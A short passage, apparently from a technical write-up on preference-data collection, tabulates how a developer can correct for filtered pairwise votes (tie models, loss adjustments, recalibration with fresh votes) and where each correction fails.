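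The available corrections depend mainly on what the developer saved.

| What survives | What a developer can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, including ties | Train on every vote or on vote shares, and fit a tie model with an estimated tie parameter | Rao-Kupper and Davidson give different strengths for the same votes |
| All votes, but the developer still wants to filter | Select with some votes and label with others, or keep a weighted random sample of the rejects | New labels don't restore the original mix of pairs, and a small sample of rejects adds noise |
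| The filtered set and the rule | Put the rule into the loss | Overcorrects if votes are copied or pairs are mixed, and dropped ties also require θ |
| The filtered set and a few hundred new, unfiltered votes | Recalibrate, by topic if there are enough votes | One temperature can't repair uneven inflation |
| The filtered set alone | Look for missing vote margins | Can't recover the original strengths |
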